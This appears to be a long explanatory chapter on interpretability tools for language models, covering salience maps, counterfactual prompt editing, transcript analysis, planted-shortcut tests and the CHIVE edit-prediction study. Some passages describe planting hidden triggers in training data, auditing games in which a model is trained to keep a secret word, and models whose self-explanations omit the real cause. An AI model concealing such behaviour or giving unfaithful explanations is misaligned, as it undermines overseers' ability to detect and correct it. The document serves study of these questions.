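In the main case, an invented developer is building a feature that recommends dishes. The developer writes a few-shot prompt, which teaches the task through worked examples. Each of the three examples lists a diner's likes and dislikes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. The developer tests the prompt on a diner who likes cheese, can't eat eggs and is considering a quiche Lorraine. Gemma, an open model from Google, correctly identifies eggs as an ingredient but still recommends the tart: "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

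The developer selects the recommendation and asks for scores by sentence. In the version in Google's tutorial *Prompt Engineering with Sequence Salience*, the instruction at the top of the prompt scores highest, followed by the analysis lines of the three examples. The highest-scoring analysis line is for an onion soup and contains a warning that the soup has onions, which that diner dislikes, yet the next line reads "You have to try it." The developer corrects that next line and reruns the model, which now gives the right recommendation.

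The rerun is good evidence that the faulty line contributed to this reply. The map's role in finding the mistake is less clear, because it highlighted the line above and the developer found the mistake by reading on. The onion-soup analysis is the longest of the three, with ten words compared with eight and six, so adding up the word scores could have put it first even if each word mattered equally. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction at the top has only seven words. The analysis lines might also score highly because they teach the model the format of an answer. Selecting only "worth trying" would have been a better way to investigate the recommendation itself.

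A developer could check three examples by eye in a minute. The map would be more useful for a prompt with 50 examples, but the case doesn't test that.

Tenney and colleagues then add principles to the prompt, including one that the recommendation should be clear about dietary restrictions. The model replies "Not suitable for you", and the map gives that principle and the model's own analysis equally high scores. When Google moved the principles from before the examples to after them, the influence spread over more of the prompt, but the reply became terser, as another principle required. The tutorial suggests that later placement might work better if the same pattern appeared in many test examples.

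### A sharper map and the same wrong answer

Another case uses GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. In the problem, a carnival booth takes in $1,000 over five days and has to pay $105 in costs. The prompt includes all the working except the final subtraction. Gemma set up the subtraction correctly but answered $995 instead of $895.

The map gave similar scores to the two numbers in the subtraction and to all the earlier answers. The developer suspected that the cause was the calculator notes in the text, such as "<<50\*3=150>>", which the dataset includes so that a model can call an external calculator. After the developer deleted the notes, the map highlighted the two numbers and the steps they came from much more strongly, but the model's answer was still wrong. A larger Gemma model also got the problem wrong, and its map was much like the smaller model's.

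For this problem, the edit is evidence against the idea that the notes caused the error. Tenney and colleagues say that deleting the notes "does focus the model", but the change in the map may have a simpler cause. With the notes in place, each result appears twice in a row, as in "<<50\*3=150>>150". Deleting one copy could concentrate the scores on the other even if the model used the number as before.

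The restaurant edit corrected the reply although, according to Google, the salience map looked largely the same afterwards, whereas the maths edit changed the map but left the answer wrong. The new reply is therefore the better test of an edit, and the map is useful only for deciding what to edit next. Tenney and colleagues similarly describe salience scores as useful heuristics that mostly do not predict a model's behaviour causally. Their evidence consists of case studies, and they did not compare developers who had the map with developers who had only the prompt and a button to rerun it.

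### Attribution from edited prompts

Gradients are unavailable when a model is offered only through an online service that returns text. A tool can still estimate attribution by deleting parts of the prompt and seeing how the reply changes, as LIME does with a classifier. Some versions also need the model's token probabilities. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, describes one that blanks out a sentence and measures how much less probable the original reply becomes. IBM's open-source toolkit *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) includes both edit-based and gradient-based methods.

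Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis*, built a system called LLM Analyzer that needs only the text of the replies. Deleting words at random would produce nonsense, so the system first works out which words can go:

1. A grammar parser finds which word each word depends on. In "intense pain in the neck", both "intense" and "in the neck" depend on "pain".
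2. The system marks each word as removable or not, according to its grammatical role. An adjective can usually go, but the subject of a sentence can't.
3. It joins every word that can't be removed to the word it depends on, so that "in" and "the neck" stay together.
4. It generates every combination of the resulting segments that keeps the grammar intact. If "pain" goes, so does everything that depends on it.

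One prompt begins with a sentence about a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and feels burning when she urinates. Her age, the pregnancy and the number of weeks can each be kept or deleted. The ending can be "with burning upon urination", "with burning" or nothing. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions, including the original, whereas keeping or deleting each of the sentence's 13 words separately would give 8,192.

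Cheng and colleagues ran the method on 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, textbooks and news. A grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of the edited versions. Some of their examples are still odd, such as "Requires States to allocate funds according", so the figure does not mean that nearly all the versions read naturally. Users can also replace a segment instead of deleting it, with alternatives they write themselves or a language model suggests.

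Attribution requires a numeric output, so the user defines a yes-or-no rule for the reply, such as whether it contains "Nitrofurantoin". The system sends each version of the prompt to the model five times, records how often the rule holds, and uses these rates to estimate Shapley values for the segments. Five replies give only a rough estimate of each rate (if the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points), though the Shapley calculation combines many versions. The rule can also count replies it shouldn't, such as one explaining why nitrofurantoin would be dangerous.

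In the paper's example, a fictional trainee doctor asks GPT-3.5 to choose a treatment for a pregnant woman with a urinary infection. The correct option is nitrofurantoin. The scores are highest for "burning upon urination" and two other segments, and the pregnancy also counts in the drug's favour. The trainee then looks at the versions that keep both the symptom and "at 22 weeks gestation". The model still chooses nitrofurantoin in most of them, but in 20 it does so less than half the time. Finally, she changes 22 weeks to 38, when doctors should no longer prescribe the drug, according to the paper. The model then chooses it less often, but still does so in some versions.

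That last result could matter to patients, and the trainee found it by using her medical knowledge to choose the replacement. She could tell from the attribution scores that the model used the segment about the stage of pregnancy, but not whether it would respond properly to a later stage.

### How eight people used the scores

Cheng and colleagues watched eight people use the system for about an hour each. The participants had to explain why GPT-3.5 named a particular Canadian actor in answer to a question that required combining several facts. All looked at the attribution scores first. After that, they most often filtered the edited prompts. Nearly all searched for the shortest deletion that changed the answer, and one found that removing two seemingly irrelevant segments was enough. They also kept going back to the edited text. One said that "seeing which words you removed or not is essential."

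Participants rated the system 4.62 out of 5 for exploring what would happen if the text changed, but only 3.75 for explaining why the model gave its answer. Two had trouble interpreting the Shapley values. So people largely followed the loop of noticing, editing and checking when they used the scores, and found the edits easier to understand. The study did not compare the system with another tool or measure whether participants' explanations were right. Six researchers also tried the system in interviews, and some wanted to use it for summaries and other open-ended text. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable yes-or-no rule is hard to write for such tasks.

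### CafGa: word groups chosen by the user

Grammatical units don't always match units of meaning, so *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose which words to score together. The tool deletes these groups in many combinations, collects ten replies from the model for each version and estimates a Shapley value for every group.

This takes far more computation than computing a gradient. With the tool's default limit, 14 groups would need up to 2,076 variants of the prompt, or 20,760 replies. The interactive version therefore tests only as many variants as it can in a reasonable time, which makes the scores less precise.

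CafGa also tests its scores with two curves. For the deletion curve, it removes the highest-scoring groups first and plots how far the prediction moves from the original. For the insertion curve, it starts with an empty text and adds the highest-scoring groups first. If the scores are good, removing only a few groups should change the prediction, and adding only a few should restore it. The tool turns the area under the curve into a fidelity score.

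The worked example also involves a restaurant, whose only dish is steak tartare, and a customer who loves beef but doesn't want to eat raw meat. GPT-4o mini correctly advises against the restaurant. With whole sentences as groups, the explanation has a fidelity of 0.77. The user then separates phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the fidelity rises to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model followed the correct reasoning.

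The higher fidelity is much weaker evidence than that. The curves count the share of words removed, so isolating a few important words will usually improve the score regardless of how the model uses them. The tool also used deletion to calculate the attributions, a circularity that Boyle and colleagues acknowledge. Editing the prompt would test the model's reasoning more directly. If the user changed "only dish" to "most popular dish" and added that the restaurant also grills steaks to order, the model should recommend the restaurant. If it still didn't, its answer might depend on "raw meat" regardless of what else the customer could eat.

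Boyle and colleagues tested CafGa in two stages. First, ten people used it to create explanations for several kinds of task. Then four people with machine-learning experience compared these explanations with the output of two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, and chose the one that most helped them understand how the model reached its answer and whether that answer was right.

| Task | Made with CafGa | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
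|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Faulty few-shot prompts | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Questions combining several facts | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Long articles | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| All tasks | 64% | 28% | 8% |

Four judges made ten comparisons each, so the 64% is based on about 40 choices and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 77%. That is well above the one-third expected by chance, although repeated choices by the same judge are not fully independent. The task closest to prompt debugging used faulty prompts modelled on the restaurant case from Sequence Salience. On that task, CafGa only tied with an automatic method, and the result is based on very few choices. The judges' preferences also don't show that the explanations were correct, since people may prefer groups that look sensible even if the model doesn't treat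 those words as a unit.

### ELIA: attributions put into words

Many people find salience maps hard to read, even when the tool divides the text well. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents an open-source web application that explains the maps in ordinary language. It calculates attributions for OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, then sends the map and a summary of the highest scores to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model that can read images, which writes the explanation. Two other pages analyse OLMo-2's internal representations.

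The larger model could misread the map, so ELIA checks what it writes. The model first splits its explanation into separate claims. A program compares claims about numbers with the actual scores, and the same model judges whether the vaguer claims are plausible. The results for the three attribution methods were:

| Attribution method | Claims that passed |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based saliency | 59 of 68 (86.8%) |
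| Integrated gradients | 56 of 61 (91.8%) |
| Deleting parts of the input | 66 of 75 (88.0%) |

About one claim in nine failed, even though the model that wrote the claims also judged some of them. Eidt and Feldhus limit this circularity by using fixed rules and direct comparisons wherever possible.

The check is also easier to pass than it sounds. In one example, about the capital of France, the explanation was that the word "of" had helped the model connect "capital" to "France" and reach the correct answer, "Paris". ELIA marked this as verified because the average score for "of" was 0.15, above the threshold of 0.08. That score shows only that "of" had some influence according to the map, but a reader who sees "verified" beside the whole sentence may well also believe the claim about what the word did.

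Eidt and Feldhus also ran a study with 18 computer science students, most of whom had little or moderate experience of language models. The students rated the attribution page lower than the other two pages, and its heatmap got the study's lowest median rating, 3 out of 5 for ease of use. On multiple-choice questions about what they had seen, novices averaged 95%, students with intermediate experience 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

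Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system reduced barriers to understanding. But nobody answered the questions without the written explanations, so the students might have done just as well with the maps alone. A test can't measure much difference between groups when nearly everyone gets nearly everything right. With 18 people, a correlation would also have to reach about 0.47 to be significant. The students often asked the person running the session for help, too.

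ELIA does not support controlled edits to a prompt, and Eidt and Feldhus list counterfactual editing as a tool it may still need. Students can read a fluent explanation of why the model gave its answer, but to test that explanation they have to write a new prompt themselves.

### Slicing without a labelled dataset

Of the three original operations, attribution is the one that all these tools have kept:

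| Tool | Attribution | Edits | Slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence Salience | gradients, added up over segments | by hand, with an immediate rerun | available in LIT, but each salience map covers one prompt |
| LLM Analyzer | Shapley values from edited prompts | automatic deletions and chosen replacements | only groups of edited versions of one prompt |
| CafGa | Shapley values for chosen word groups | automatic deletions | none |
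| ELIA | three methods, with a written explanation | no editing tools | none |

LLM Analyzer lets users group and filter results, but every row in its table is a variant of the same prompt. A user can learn that a model's treatment advice depends on the stage of pregnancy in one patient's description, but not how often that advice is wrong for pregnant patients in general. According to Google PAIR's project page, LIT still offers slicing and generators alongside salience maps, but Google's tutorial leaves combining salience results over many prompts to future research.

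Some newer tools extend counterfactual editing. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) is an open-source tool for models that write code. The user can replace any token of the output, for example "return" with "print", and the model continues from there. TokenScope also groups its measurements by expression, statement or block of code, which suit programs better than sentences do. However, it uses attention weights to show influence, and it works on one output at a time. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) applies the same idea to software agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks in many steps. A developer can pause the agent, change a prompt or a command, and let it continue. Anthropic's CHIVE automates edits to prompts on a much larger scale.

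The closest replacements for slicing are tools that analyse transcripts, the full records of what a model or agent did. One transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts* by the research organisation Transluce, so people can't read many of them. Transluce's tool Docent uses a language model to read each transcript and answer a written question about it. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the question is whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, why. A further step groups the answers by cause. Docent also has a query language for numerical questions, such as each model's average score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers an open-source tool for similar work, described in AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

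These groups are less exact than Errudite's because a language model has to interpret a description such as "tried to open files that don't exist", while a condition such as "more than 20 words" selects the same examples every time. Even Errudite's expert users disagreed about what one written description covered. Transluce tries to reduce this problem by helping users refine a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed instructions for the model that judges the transcripts. Users should still label a sample by hand and compare their labels with the model's.

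Other recent methods automate the search for failures but have familiar weaknesses. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a language model names the first major mistake in each wrong answer, then sorts the mistakes into categories. This covers far more errors than Seo and colleagues could read, but like their analysis, it leaves out the right answers needed for comparison. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports slices found by automatic search, including one from a long-document test with a 93% error rate, and warns that such results are only candidates until a separate test confirms them. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduce labelling by having their method choose which errors a person should check. For several slices of toxic comments, it came close to full accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels, but toxicity is a classification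 task, so the method remains untested on free text.

Tan and colleagues come closest to combining attribution with data slicing. For failures to follow instructions, they divided each text into the instruction, the task and the reply so far, and averaged the scores for each part. In the smallest model, the instruction did not count against the wrong token on average. In two larger models it did, and the change appeared only in the cases those models got right. Part of this result follows from the method, because the scores roughly add up to Δ, which must be negative when a model prefers the better token. The useful information is how the change divides among the three parts.

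A developer can restore much of the original combination by building a small dataset. For the restaurant prompt, it might contain 40 invented pairs of diner and dish. In half of them, the dish contains something the diner can't eat. The developer knows the right recommendation for each pair, so LIT can measure accuracy on each half and on narrower slices, such as dishes whose names don't mention the problem ingredient.

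The developer then runs the faulty and the corrected prompt on all 40 dishes. Suppose the correction fixes the model's answers for ten unsuitable dishes and introduces no new errors. McNemar's test gives p = 0.002, which is much better evidence than the single quiche example. The suitable dishes serve as a control, because a prompt that made the model reject every dish would also give the right answer for all the unsuitable ones.

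## Do the explanations identify real causes?

When a salience map and an edit conflict, a developer should trust the edit. But developers usually look at the maps first, and maps from different methods can conflict too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four LIT maps of one film-review sentence, all for the same BERT classifier. The gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated famous names with good reviews could find evidence for or against that in these maps.

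Some disagreement between the methods is reasonable, because they measure different things. To call one wrong, we need a definition of faithfulness that a method can fail to meet. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives one with two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of edits to within a stated tolerance, and the edited inputs must be of a kind the model was trained on. Gradient methods fall short on the first condition, because they measure the effect of a very small change to the input, while the user wants to know the effect of removing a word. Methods that blank out words fall short on the second.

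*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines two errors that models can make when they list the information they relied on. An omission leaves out something that influenced the answer, and a false attribution names something that didn't. Other explanations, such as attribution maps, can contain the same errors. Both need checking, because a map that highlighted every word would never omit anything.

### Planting a shortcut

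To test for omissions, researchers can plant a shortcut, so that they know in advance what the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues used made-up tokens, #0 and #1, in three kinds of rule:

- **Single token:** #0 anywhere in the text means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

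They copied examples from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and labelled each copy by the rule, regardless of its content. These additions made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put one special token into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a special token alone did not help predict the label.

The team applied all three rules to SST, whose sentences average 20 tokens; IMDB film reviews, which are about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. On test sets where the rule determined every label, these models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The shortcut must therefore have produced the correct answers. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell by less than one percentage point,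 so the models had learned the real task too.

Bastings and colleagues then checked where each attribution method ranked the planted tokens, using two measures:

Precision = share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut

Mean rank = how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find every shortcut token

The table gives precision over the nine combinations of dataset and rule, with integrated gradients and LIME at their best main settings for each model.

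| Method | BERT, average | BERT, lowest | LSTM, average | LSTM, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

### Why the best method depends on the model and the task

The simplest method was almost perfect on BERT but the worst of the four on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make its gradients less noisy.

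Accuracy also depends on the task and the complexity of the rule. On the LSTM, the gradient norm found the single planted token in 95% of SST sentences and in all the IMDB reviews, but in only 37% of the Wikipedia comments. Gradient times input was perfect on the LSTM for every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context rule on IMDB, so testing it only on single tokens would have made it look more reliable than it was.

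Small choices within a method made as much difference as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in a word's gradient instead of taking their norm lowered precision on BERT from 0.98 to about 0.4, because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input on BERT with the usual all-zero baseline, but improved when the baseline was BERT's mask token. LIME mostly worked better when words were replaced with the "unknown" token instead of the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because the mask token doesn't appear in the task's training data.

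Mean rank can also show failures that precision misses. For the ordered pair in Wikipedia comments, gradient norm and gradient average had similar precision on the LSTM, at 0.56 and 0.60. But to find both planted tokens, a user would have to read, on average, 13 tokens down the gradient norm ranking and 21 down the gradient average ranking.

For BERT in LIT, the gradient norm is a good starting point for finding a suspicious word, and an edit can then show which way the word pushed the prediction. For another model, repeating the test makes more sense than reusing the ranking. Each figure also comes from one training run on a two-label English task, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

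### From planted cues to natural ones

The planted tokens are unusually easy to detect. They appear nowhere in the original data, they determine the label perfectly in the added examples, and those examples make up about a sixth of the training set. Natural cues are usually weaker and often have legitimate uses too.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted something more realistic. They put one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify sentiment. Only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name. That was enough to change the results considerably:

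| True sentiment | Accuracy with original actor | With "good" actor | With "bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted actor name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name appeared with the opposite sentiment from training. A name that appeared in only 0.1% of training reviews, and matched the sentiment 80% of the time, still lowered accuracy on such test reviews by four points.

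Weaker cues also make an attribution method harder to evaluate. In the earlier test, the planted tokens should always have ranked highest. Here, the model still classified 54% of positive reviews correctly after the "bad" actor's name was inserted. The name may have lowered the score in those reviews, but it didn't decide the label, so an attribution map that always ranked the name first would be wrong about some of them.

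Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a few attention heads (components that move information between words) in the network's last layers responded strongly to the planted names. They copied the activity along the route through these heads from a run with the "bad" actor into a run with a random name, which reproduced 57% of the accuracy drop on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. The route is therefore a real cause, though a good part of the effect travels by other routes. Their proposed attribution method traces the decisions of such heads back to individual words.

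To check explanations that involve naturally occurring cues, researchers have to edit the cues to establish whether the model relies on them. Ravuru and Srivastava edited ten patterns out of MultiNLI examples without changing the true label. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six, and the counts were the same over three training runs. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data, so a cue that affects one model may not affect another.

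In film reviews, the same procedure tested 13 words and phrases that strongly predicted sentiment and found that BERT used none of them as a shortcut. This is partly because an edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative will usually substitute another negative word, so a good classifier should give the same answer. A salience map would probably still highlight "terrible", correctly, because the word matters to the prediction. Planted tests can't reveal this difference between influential and spurious words, because every token they count as correct is spurious by design.

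Newer tests for large language models also evaluate attributions by changing the input. Tan and colleagues used 60 natural failures to compare the plain gradient with two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through the network layer by layer. Changing the input according to the scores fixed all 60 failures with either form of propagation and 58 (96.7%) with the gradient. A difference of two cases is too small to show which method is best.

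Such comparisons can also be unfair. In some tests, a token's score sets the probability of keeping it in the text. A method whose scores average 0.6 would keep about 60 tokens of a 100-token prompt, and a method that averages 0.2 would keep about 20. The first would probably preserve the model's answer better even if it ranked the tokens less accurately. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text.

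### Adding up attributions over a dataset

A single map shows what may have mattered once. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, combine thousands of maps to look for habits of the model. They used the gradient norm because of the planted-shortcut results, and proceeded as follows:

1. Compute a map for each text and keep its five highest-scoring tokens.
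2. Turn the map into a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry is the token's score, or zero if it isn't among the five.
3. Group texts with similar lists, using a standard clustering method.
4. Read the tokens with the highest average score in each group.

They first checked the method on SST with planted two-token rules. One cluster contained all 227 planted examples and nothing else.

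They divided 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative into five clusters. In four of them, the top tokens were words such as "terrible" and "boring". In the fifth, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", because many reviewers end with a rating such as "3/10", which reveals the label. About 98% of the reviews in this cluster contained a rating. That share never exceeded 16% in clusters based on ordinary representations of the text and reached only 13% in those based on integrated gradients, so the choice of attribution method mattered here too.

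The cluster contained only half of the 245 reviews with ratings. In most of the others, the digits had low attribution scores. The model may have relied on the rest of the review, or the gradient may have understated the digits' influence, and we can't tell which from the maps. Deleting the ratings from both groups and comparing how often the prediction changes would help distinguish these explanations.

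Ebert and colleagues did run edits on the Wikipedia comments. They took the ten tokens with the highest average scores in toxic comments, added each one to 10,000 non-toxic comments, and then masked the same tokens in toxic ones. They compared the results with two other lists:

| Source of the words | Average rise in toxicity score when added | Average fall when masked |
|---|---|---|
| Combined attributions | 41 points | 34 points |
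| Words most associated with toxic labels in the data | 31 points | 22 points |
| Terms for identity groups, from earlier research | 6 points | 12 points |

The combined attributions clearly pick out words with a strong effect. It is less clear whether the model is wrong to respond to them, because the ten words are swear words and insults, including "idiot", and adding one to a polite comment may make it toxic. The small average for identity terms is somewhat reassuring, but an average can hide individual failures. For example, the classifier gave an 85% probability of toxicity to a comment that merely called something disrespectful to gay people.

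The maps also exposed faults in the dataset. One dense cluster consisted of comments beginning "redirect talk:", which Wikipedia's software had generated. They made up more than 1% of the test set, and a classifier can classify them all correctly without learning anything about toxicity.

Ebert and colleagues also examined 200 misclassified comments and found the predictions for 28 of them puzzling. They looked for training comments with similar attribution maps, and these suggested an explanation in 22 cases. In one, the classifier called the harmless comment "fine with me . ck" toxic, apparently because "ck" often appears in disguised swear words. A list based on simple word statistics explained 20 of the 28. Attribution therefore had no clear advantage, since the difference was small and the researchers judged the explanations themselves.

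Some of the less puzzling "errors" look like bad labels, such as an insult containing "loser" that an annotator had marked non-toxic. Ebert and colleagues didn't search for label errors systematically or count them. A developer could use the method to find them by looking for texts whose maps resemble those of one class but which are labelled as the other.

### Explanations of untrained networks

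In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. It tested a huge number of points in the brain without correcting for chance, much as iSEA tests hundreds of words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to language models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an analysis that finds a learned mechanism in one is wrong. The team ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's internal measurements correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level, and a simple classifier trained on its representations predicted sentiment better than chance. The team also cites earlier experiments in which salience maps still looked plausible after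 researchers randomised the weights.

Correcting for multiple tests deals with the chance correlations, but a classifier's high accuracy still doesn't show that the network computed anything useful. Even a network with random weights turns different words into different numbers, so a classifier trained on those numbers can learn which ones go with "terrible" and predict sentiment from information that was already in the text.

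The proposed control is to run the same analysis on many random networks and see how often they do as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

For attribution, the score could be the correlation between each word's attribution and the true effect of editing that word. If 3 of 100 random networks matched or beat the trained model, p would be 4 ÷ 101, or 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below 0.05, provided none matches or beats the trained model.

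The team's own experiments used 100 random networks and studied internal representations, not salience maps. Every layer of the ordinary BERT model predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. Some layers did pass this control on two other tasks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. For the locations of places, the trained model's last layers clearly beat them, although much of the information was already present in the word embeddings.

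It also applies to LIT's TCAV feature, whose significance test only compares results within the same trained model. An untrained network could probably also separate the reviews about acting from random ones, since the user chose the acting reviews by words such as "actor". Running TCAV on an untrained copy would show how much of the score depends on training.

A model with random weights is a weak control, and the team suggests others for more specific questions. Shuffling the labels tests whether a result depends on the real labels, resetting one part of the network tests that part's contribution, and a partly trained copy shows when a pattern appeared. The team also recommends reporting how much an explanation varies with the data and settings.

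Even these controls can't help when several explanations fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off A alone or B alone changes nothing. One researcher could conclude that A produces the output and another that B does, and the evidence would fit both. Setting either unit to 1 when X is 0 does change the output, which shows that both matter. The newsgroup classifier may have the same structure, with "Posting" and "Host" in place of A and B, so it is worth adding suspected words as well as deleting them.

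A published claim that a model relies on some word or concept needs a control. The framework isn't meant for generating hypotheses, so someone who uses a map only to decide which word to edit next doesn't need 100 random networks.

### CHIVE: predicting what an edit will do

An explanation can be judged without a planted cause if it makes predictions. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will respond to edited inputs. Karvonen and colleagues built a large test of this kind with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the software behind the randomNum example. It starts mainly from real conversations with chatbots and works in four steps:

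1. The model under study writes 30 responses to each prompt.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. An investigator, also Opus, tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. The model under study writes 30 new responses after each edit, and a separate model counts how many show the behaviour.
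4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed cause, and CHIVE discards weak cases.

Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues leave out anything in between. For randomNum, where the original error rate was 87%, the thresholds work like this:

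| Edit | Error rate afterwards | Change in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | true |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | left out |
| Add a comment explaining what they do | 73% | 13 | false |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% | 7 | false |

The wide gap between the thresholds makes it less likely that labels are wrong by chance, because a difference between two sets of 30 responses can have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. The false claims are also hard to spot immediately, since the investigator thought each one was worth testing.

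After filtering, 1,294 claims remained for Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 for Qwen3-8B. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- An **activation oracle** is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text.
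- A **natural-language autoencoder** writes a description of the activations at a chosen token.
- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks the activations down into a few features, each with a short label.

None of them helped on either model. The table gives the results for Gemma with three predictors. The measure is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

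| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when they varied the number of tool calls and tokens, and when they had another model improve the instructions overnight. The tools changed between 8% and 16% of the predictor's answers, but mostly moved it towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, this shift raised accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% and lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%.

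One failure suggests why. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel the user had never mentioned, "xqc", copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly answered that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions generally covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

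These tools read internal activations rather than scoring individual words, as the salience maps in LIT and similar tools do, so the result is only indirect evidence about salience maps. A salience map at least gives a possible link between a word in the prompt and the output, which the descriptions almost never did. Gradient scores would be a natural fourth tool to test. LIME and Shapley values would not qualify because they rerun the model on edited text, which the test's rules forbid.

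*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the SHAP attribution scores of 116 internal features, identified with sparse autoencoders, with the effect of artificially strengthening each feature. The size of the score correlated with the size of the effect at only 0.26 to 0.28, and the scores did not reliably predict the effect's direction.

### Why tools do better on planted behaviour

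The same kinds of activation tool have worked well in "auditing games", in which researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and an investigator tries to discover it. In one game, researchers train a model to keep a word secret. Investigators can find the word by looking for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the conversation, since training has made the secret word stand out.

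In CHIVE's cases, the prompt already contains the cause of the error, along with hundreds of words that don't cause it. Finding "max" among the model's active concepts gives the predictor no new information, because it can already see "max" in the prompt. The predictor needs to know whether that word produces the error. Planted shortcuts such as #0 may make attribution methods look more accurate than they are, because nothing else in the text resembles them.

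Models' explanations of their own behaviour have the same difficulty with natural causes. Asked to pick two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The reasoning left out the show's position, which is an omission in the terminology of *Did the Model Use That?*.

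Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models on the results of CHIVE's edits. The models became about as good as Opus 4.8 at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Training them to explain their behaviour in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they misled strong ones because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

### What attribution adds if one can run the edit

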